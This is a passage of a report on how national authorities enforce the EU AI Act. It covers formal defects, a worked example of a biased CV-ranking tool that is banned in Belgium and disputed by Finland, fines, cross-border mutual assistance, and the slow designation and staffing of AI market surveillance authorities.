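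Article 83 covers formal defects: missing or incorrect CE markings and declarations of conformity, missing registration, a missing authorised representative and unavailable technical documentation. The authority does not have to show that the system poses a risk. It first orders the provider to correct the defect and can take the system off the market if the defect persists. Unavailable documentation seems out of place among formal defects, because an authority can hardly tell whether a system meets the substantive rules without its technical documentation.

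When an AI system is part of a product covered by a law in Section A of Annex I, Article 74(4) replaces the procedures in Articles 79 to 83 with that law's own procedures, provided they give equivalent protection and have the same aim. A faulty AI system that reads medical scans would therefore normally go through medical-device procedures. Those procedures focus on patients' health and safety, so a company or an authority could dispute whether they are equivalent when the problem is discrimination.

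### A recruitment tool in three countries

Suppose a company starts selling a CV-ranking tool in Belgium, Portugal and Finland in January 2028. The company built the tool's model only for this purpose, so national authorities are responsible, and the tool is too new to qualify for the exemption for older systems. In the spring, a rejected applicant complains to the Belgian authority. The authority finds that the company trained the tool on past hiring decisions without checking them for bias, which breaches Article 10 of the AI Act. In the authority's tests, the tool also ranks women below men with comparable CVs.

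| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 September 2028 | The authority sends the company its findings |
| 18 September | Earliest end of the company's time to respond |
| 20 September | The authority orders the company to correct or withdraw the tool |
| 11 October | Latest possible deadline for complying |
| 16 October | The company has only added a warning to the manual, so the authority bans sales in Belgium and notifies the Commission and the other Member States |
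| 4 December | Finland objects because its own tests found no difference between men and women |
| 16 January 2029 | The time for objections ends |
| 16 April 2029 | The Commission's deadline for deciding |

Meanwhile, employers in Finland can keep buying the tool. The company must correct it there too, but the Belgian authority cannot enforce that duty in Finland, and the Finnish authority does not think the tool needs correcting.

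Portugal's position is less clear. Article 11(9) lifts the presumption of non-compliance when an authority "in another Member State" reaches the opposite conclusion. On a literal reading, Finland's tests could lift it for Portugal too. The Portuguese authority could still carry out its own investigation, using the Belgian evidence.

If the Commission upholds the ban, all 27 Member States must restrict the tool, but this will come more than seven months after the findings letter. If Finland had not objected, the ban would have counted as justified in January. If the case had concerned a prohibited practice, such as emotion recognition at work, the time for objections would have ended on 15 November 2028 and the Commission would have had until 15 December to decide.

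### How high the fines can go

Article 99 sets each maximum fine as both a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to a large company and the lower one to a small or medium-sized company. The Belgian case falls in the first row.

| Breach | Maximum in the Act | Large company, turnover €2 billion | Small company, turnover €8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's high-risk duties, including data quality | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | €240,000 |
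| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% | €140 million | €560,000 |
| False or incomplete information | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | €80,000 |

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that the 2021 draft set the same maximum fine for breaching the data quality requirements as for prohibited practices, €30 million or 6% of turnover. Under that draft, the large company would have risked a fine of €120 million, twice the current maximum.

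The European Union's AI Omnibus extended the lower maximum fine to small mid-caps (companies that have outgrown the small-business category but are not yet large), but not for prohibited practices. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €120 million risks a fine of at most €3.6 million for poor data but up to €35 million, almost a third of its turnover, for a prohibited practice.

Actual fines depend on factors such as the gravity of the breach, the number of people affected, intent and cooperation. Authorities must also consider fines that other countries have already imposed for the same breach, which suggests that more than one country can fine a company for it. For a small provider, losing its market for seven months could easily cost more than €240,000.

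### Where a case can go wrong

The Belgian authority's tests may be too small to distinguish bias from chance. Suppose it submitted 100 CVs with men's names and 100 comparable CVs with women's names, and the tool shortlisted 50 men and 44 women. Even if the tool treated both groups alike, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 40% of the time. With 2,000 CVs in each group and the same percentages, it would almost never appear by chance. Large software tests are often inexpensive, so an authority can rarely justify a small one. It should also rely on the company's documents, because a missing bias check is a breach whatever the test results.

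Skipping the hearing could undo a well-founded case. If the authority had spent months on its evaluation and then banned the tool without hearing the company, it would struggle to convince a court that the matter was too urgent to wait 10 working days. The company could then get the ban overturned without defending its data.

Checking a correction once may also not be enough, because a retrained model that passes in October may behave differently after an update in November. Authorities must have procedures for checking that companies have done what they were told. For such a model, the authority would need to keep its test CVs, record the version it approved and repeat the tests after major updates. Article 16 of the Market Surveillance Regulation allows it to set conditions for further sales, such as advance notice of updates, but only if the product presents a risk in certain conditions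 or to certain end users. A tool that disadvantages women wherever employers use it does not clearly qualify, because its end users are the employers, not the applicants.

Withdrawal may come too late for downloadable software, because existing copies keep running. The authority can order a recall and ask the provider to identify who has the software, and it can send orders directly to employers. Private users are harder to reach. The AI Act defines recall in terms of systems supplied to deployers, and someone who downloads an app for personal use, such as one that undresses people in photographs, is not a deployer. The general definition of recall in the Market Surveillance Regulation includes consumers and may fill that gap, but an authority still can't disable a copy on a computer it doesn't know about.

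## How authorities coordinate and how ready they are

In the recruitment case, the Belgian authority can ban the tool in Belgium, but the company may keep its records in Portugal, and employers in Finland can still use the tool. The authority needs help from its counterparts abroad to get the records or stop the use in Finland. EU law gives national authorities forums to meet in and requires them to assist each other. This system relies on every country having an AI authority, but in June 2026 several, including Belgium, had none.

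### Forums that can only recommend

The Union Product Compliance Network covers all product sectors. Its members are representatives of each Member State, the chairs of the administrative cooperation groups (ADCOs) and the Commission. The Network agrees priorities, organises joint testing projects and staff exchanges, and evaluates national surveillance strategies. It also runs peer reviews of authorities that volunteer. The Network seeks consensus, but under the Market Surveillance Regulation its decisions are "legally non-binding recommendations". If Belgium and Finland disagree about a hiring tool, the Network can compare their test methods but cannot require either country to change its position. Only the Commission, through the safeguard procedure, or a court can do that.

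In an ADCO, the inspectors for one area of product law compare methods and plan joint checks. For AI, the European Commission's *Article 65* gives this role to a standing sub-group of the AI Board, an advisory body with one representative from each Member State. The AI Office began setting up the sub-group in July 2025. In a letter, the European Commission's *Member States' nominations for 'Phase III' AI Board sub-groups* (2025), it asked each country for one technical representative and a substitute. Countries that had not yet chosen an authority were to send someone from the body they expected to choose.

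Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC (2026), reported in June that the group had since met at Italy's cybersecurity agency in Rome. The IDPC took part although it is not Malta's main AI authority, so attendance seems to have been wider than the letter suggested. Wider attendance is sensible because in many countries the main authority will handle only some of the cases.

Two sets of inspectors deal with AI in a regulated product. For medical devices, a sub-group of the AI Board and the device regulators' coordination group have jointly answered common questions about how the AI Act and medical device law fit together, and the European Commission publishes the answers.

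Each country also needs two offices with similar names. The Market Surveillance Regulation requires a single liaison office, which represents the country's market surveillance and customs authorities across all product sectors and helps with requests from abroad. The AI Act requires a single point of contact, which is one of the country's AI market surveillance authorities. It deals with the public, other countries and the Commission on AI matters, and passes on requests for the AI Office to investigate a company. Neither law requires a country to give both jobs to the same body.

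### Asking another country for help

If the company will not hand over its training records, the Belgian authority can send a reasoned request to Portugal under Article 22 of the Market Surveillance Regulation. It must first make all appropriate efforts to get the records itself. The Portuguese authority must then investigate and, within 30 days, supply any information it considers relevant. Belgium remains responsible for the case unless Portugal agrees to take it over.

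Article 23 covers requests for action rather than information. Belgium could ask Finland to make the company correct the tool there. The Finnish authority would have to act "without delay", but the article doesn't specify a number of days.

The requested authority can refuse on these grounds:

| Ground for refusal | Information (Article 22) | Enforcement (Article 23) |
|---|---|---|
| The request lacks support | The applicant has not shown that it needs the information | The applicant has not provided enough information |
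| The request conflicts with EU product law | Not available | Available |
| The work would substantially impair the authority's own activities | Available | Available |

Finland might cite its own tests and argue that the request conflicts with EU law, but that would not answer the Belgian case on the missing bias check.

Refusals based on workload could cause more trouble. An authority with two AI specialists can plausibly say that a serious request from abroad would halt its own cases. It must give reasonable grounds for refusing, but the country asking for help would find them hard to dispute.

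Language differences can also slow cooperation. If the authorities cannot agree on a common language, each writes in its own official language and arranges a translation of what it receives. For example, a Belgian authority could send a request in Dutch and get a reply from Finland in Finnish. The 30-day period for information requests keeps running during translation.

Authorities send each other requests through ICSMS, a shared information system that the Croatian regulator HAKOM describes in *Mutual Assistance, Administrative Cooperation, and Exchange of Information Among Member States (ICSMS)*. After an in-depth check, an authority must also enter its test reports, its measures, the company's corrections and any objections from other countries. An entry about a measure also serves as the notification that starts the safeguard procedure. A test report on an AI system will help authorities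 in other countries only if it identifies the version tested.

### Joint investigations and shared testing

Article 74(11) of the AI Act lets national authorities and the Commission propose joint investigations, which the AI Office coordinates. The article covers categories of high-risk system that present a serious risk in at least two Member States, so it will be of little use before the high-risk rules start in December 2027.

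Article 9 of the Market Surveillance Regulation already allows a looser kind of cooperation, in which authorities agree on joint activities with each other, with industry bodies or with consumer organisations. They must publish the agreement, and they can use what they learn in later investigations. For instance, several authorities could check together whether customer-service chatbots tell people they are talking to a machine.

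Few countries will be able to test every kind of AI system on their own. For ordinary products, the Commission can designate public laboratories as Union testing facilities, which test products for authorities, advise the Network and develop new methods. Article 84 of the AI Act requires the Commission to designate at least one "Union AI testing support structure" to do the same for AI and to advise the AI Board and national authorities. For a small country, these structures may be the only realistic way to examine a complicated system. They could also reduce disputes like the one between Belgium and Finland if both authorities accepted the same laboratory's method before testing.

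### Bodies that protect fundamental rights

Equality bodies and similar institutions often understand discrimination better than product inspectors do. The AI Omnibus rewrote their right to information under Article 77 of the AI Act. They now request documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. The authority must provide access without undue delay, in accessible language and a machine-readable format. The authority and these bodies must also help each other and exchange information.

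The amended article no longer limits this right to the high-risk uses in Annex III, although most of the documents the AI Act requires concern high-risk systems. An equality body may find it easier to deal with another public authority than with a reluctant company, but it then depends on that authority existing and being competent and quick. The recitals therefore stress that these bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to question companies directly.

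### Late appointments

Member States had until 2 August 2025 to name at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the notified bodies. In March 2026, the European Commission's list had single points of contact for eight of the 27 Member States, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Marcelin, 2026). The list still had eight in April, and the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marked three of them, in Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as awaiting a final national decision.

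The list made the delay look somewhat worse than it was. Finland and Hungary did not appear on it, although both had already designated authorities, according to a tracker by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that follows the AI Act. On 17 June 2026 the tracker counted:

- 9 countries that had designated both kinds of authority
- 12 that had a bill, an announcement or only one of the two authorities
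- 6 that had designated neither: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece

All 27 countries had named their fundamental-rights bodies. Belgium had 20 of them, but no AI market surveillance authority from which they could request documents.

Germany's implementing law took effect on 29 July, four days before Article 74 began to apply, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026). If nothing else had changed since June, that would bring the first group to ten. The Commission can open infringement proceedings against countries that miss the deadline, but these are slow. In the meantime, companies' duties apply even where no one can enforce them.

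### Germany, Ireland and Denmark

Germany has given the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, which already regulates telecoms and energy networks. Other authorities keep responsibilities in their own sectors. Ireland has spread the work across 15 existing bodies, with the enterprise minister as the single point of contact until a new National AI Office takes over. The government planned to open that office by 2 August 2026.

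A central regulator can put its few AI specialists in one team and give the public one address for complaints. Ireland's model keeps cases with people who know the sector, but 15 bodies cannot each recruit a machine-learning team, so the model will depend heavily on the new office. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of national designations, found that most countries, like Ireland, tend to rely on several existing authorities.

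In August 2026, Denmark had AI Act authorities but had not decided who would supervise the transparency rules that had just started to apply. The Future of Life Institute counted it among the nine because a law in force since August 2025 had designated the Agency for Digital Government, the data protection authority and the court administration. That law probably covered only the parts of the AI Act that applied at the time. On 6 August 2026, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) quoted the responsible ministry as saying that work on choosing supervisors was still under way. A bill on the subject had lapsed when Denmark held an election in March, and the ministry expected to reintroduce it in the next parliamentary year.

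The chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council, Johan Busse, objected that a citizen who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry also objected, saying that companies cannot postpone compliance until the next parliamentary year and should be able to expect an authority that can give them guidance.

These differences also make it harder for countries to work together. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* that officials worried about inconsistent enforcement because national structures and capacity vary so much. They saw the single points of contact and stronger EU-level coordination as the best remedies, but not quick ones.

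### The estimate of 2,000 authorities

*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, gives a figure for this fragmentation but does not show how the firm reached it. The text refers to Commission lists of the authorities that inspect ordinary products in 38 categories, including crystal glass, fertilisers and tobacco. Its examples include Greece's recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira.

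Most of these offices will rarely, if ever, handle a case under the AI Act. Since machinery was moved out, Section A of Annex I contains only eleven product laws. The European Commission's *List of national market surveillance authorities by sector* is also arranged by product, so adding up its entries would count an authority with several sectors more than once.

Countries' own plans suggest fewer authorities than CMS estimated. Ireland has 15, Latvia was considering 12 to 14, and a Dutch bill proposed ten. If every country had as many as Ireland, the total would be about 400, although it could be higher because some countries have regional offices that inspect products. CMS's concern would still apply, because even 400 authorities could interpret the same rules differently. CMS also counted 208 fundamental-rights bodies, and for these it gives a figure for each country.

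### Staff and early activity

The AI Act requires national authorities to have enough staff with a thorough knowledge of AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Member States had to report on their authorities' money and staff by August 2025 and must do so every two years. The next reports are due in August 2027, four months before the first high-risk duties apply, which leaves little time to hire anyone if the reports show a shortage.

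According to a Council of the EU document, the Commission calculated that Member States would together have needed 117 full-time staff, or just over four per country on average, for the supervision that the AI Omnibus moved to the AI Office. The figure covers only work that national authorities no longer have to do. It does not show how many staff they have, or how many they need for the much larger range of systems they still supervise.

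Some national work has begun. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Member States shared their experience of market surveillance and prohibited practices at the AI Board's meeting on 18 November 2026. Its summary of the meeting does not identify any companies or orders.

In that month's better-known action, which concerned general-purpose models, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response. Those questions fall under a separate part of the AI Act that only the Commission enforces. The 36-person evaluation unit described in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) works under the same part. Neither the questions nor the unit's work is evidence of whether a national authority could investigate a hiring tool.

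Authorities must report to the Commission each year on prohibited practices and the measures they have taken, and these reports should provide better evidence. Article 74 has applied only since August 2026, so reports for this year can cover at most five months of surveillance under it.

### What ordinary products can tell us about AI

Authorities have had decades to learn how to inspect toys and electrical goods, yet they still check few products. Ashton cites a 2024 rate of 102 checks per million inhabitants, or about 46,000 products for an EU of some 450 million people. Even if all of these products had come from that year's 4.6 billion low-value consignments, authorities would have checked about one consignment in 100,000.

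These figures are a reason to doubt that governments will pay for extensive checks on AI. They are weaker evidence of how well such checks would work, since a quick look at a label and a week of laboratory tests can each count as one check. An inspector can run thousands of test CVs through a hiring tool in an afternoon, but each new kind of AI system may need a new test, while a laboratory can use the same method on hundreds of kettles.

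Product failure rates are also easy to misread. Authorities first check where they expect problems, so the failure rate among the products they check will usually be higher than in the market as a whole. The same will be true of AI. Border statistics, another regular source of data on product checks, will not cover AI services that users access online.

The Market Surveillance Regulation requires the Commission to evaluate it by 31 December 2026. The evaluation must examine whether the regulation has reduced the number of non-compliant products, improved enforcement and cooperation, and strengthened border controls. It must also consider the burden on smaller companies and the value of peer reviews.

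The planned European product act would revise the regulation in response to weak cooperation with customs, outdated IT and scarce resources. Only the last two matter much for online AI services. The draft that Euronews described includes centralised enforcement, which would help most where a country cannot staff its own authority. It also includes a surveillance fee, which could fill a gap in Article 15. Under that article, Member States may let authorities recover their costs from companies only in cases of non-compliance, so an authority that spends months testing an AI system and finds nothing wrong has to pay for the work itself.

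The evaluation can cover years of experience with ordinary products but almost none with AI, because the AI Act's high-risk duties will not yet apply. The next evaluation is not due until the end of 2031.
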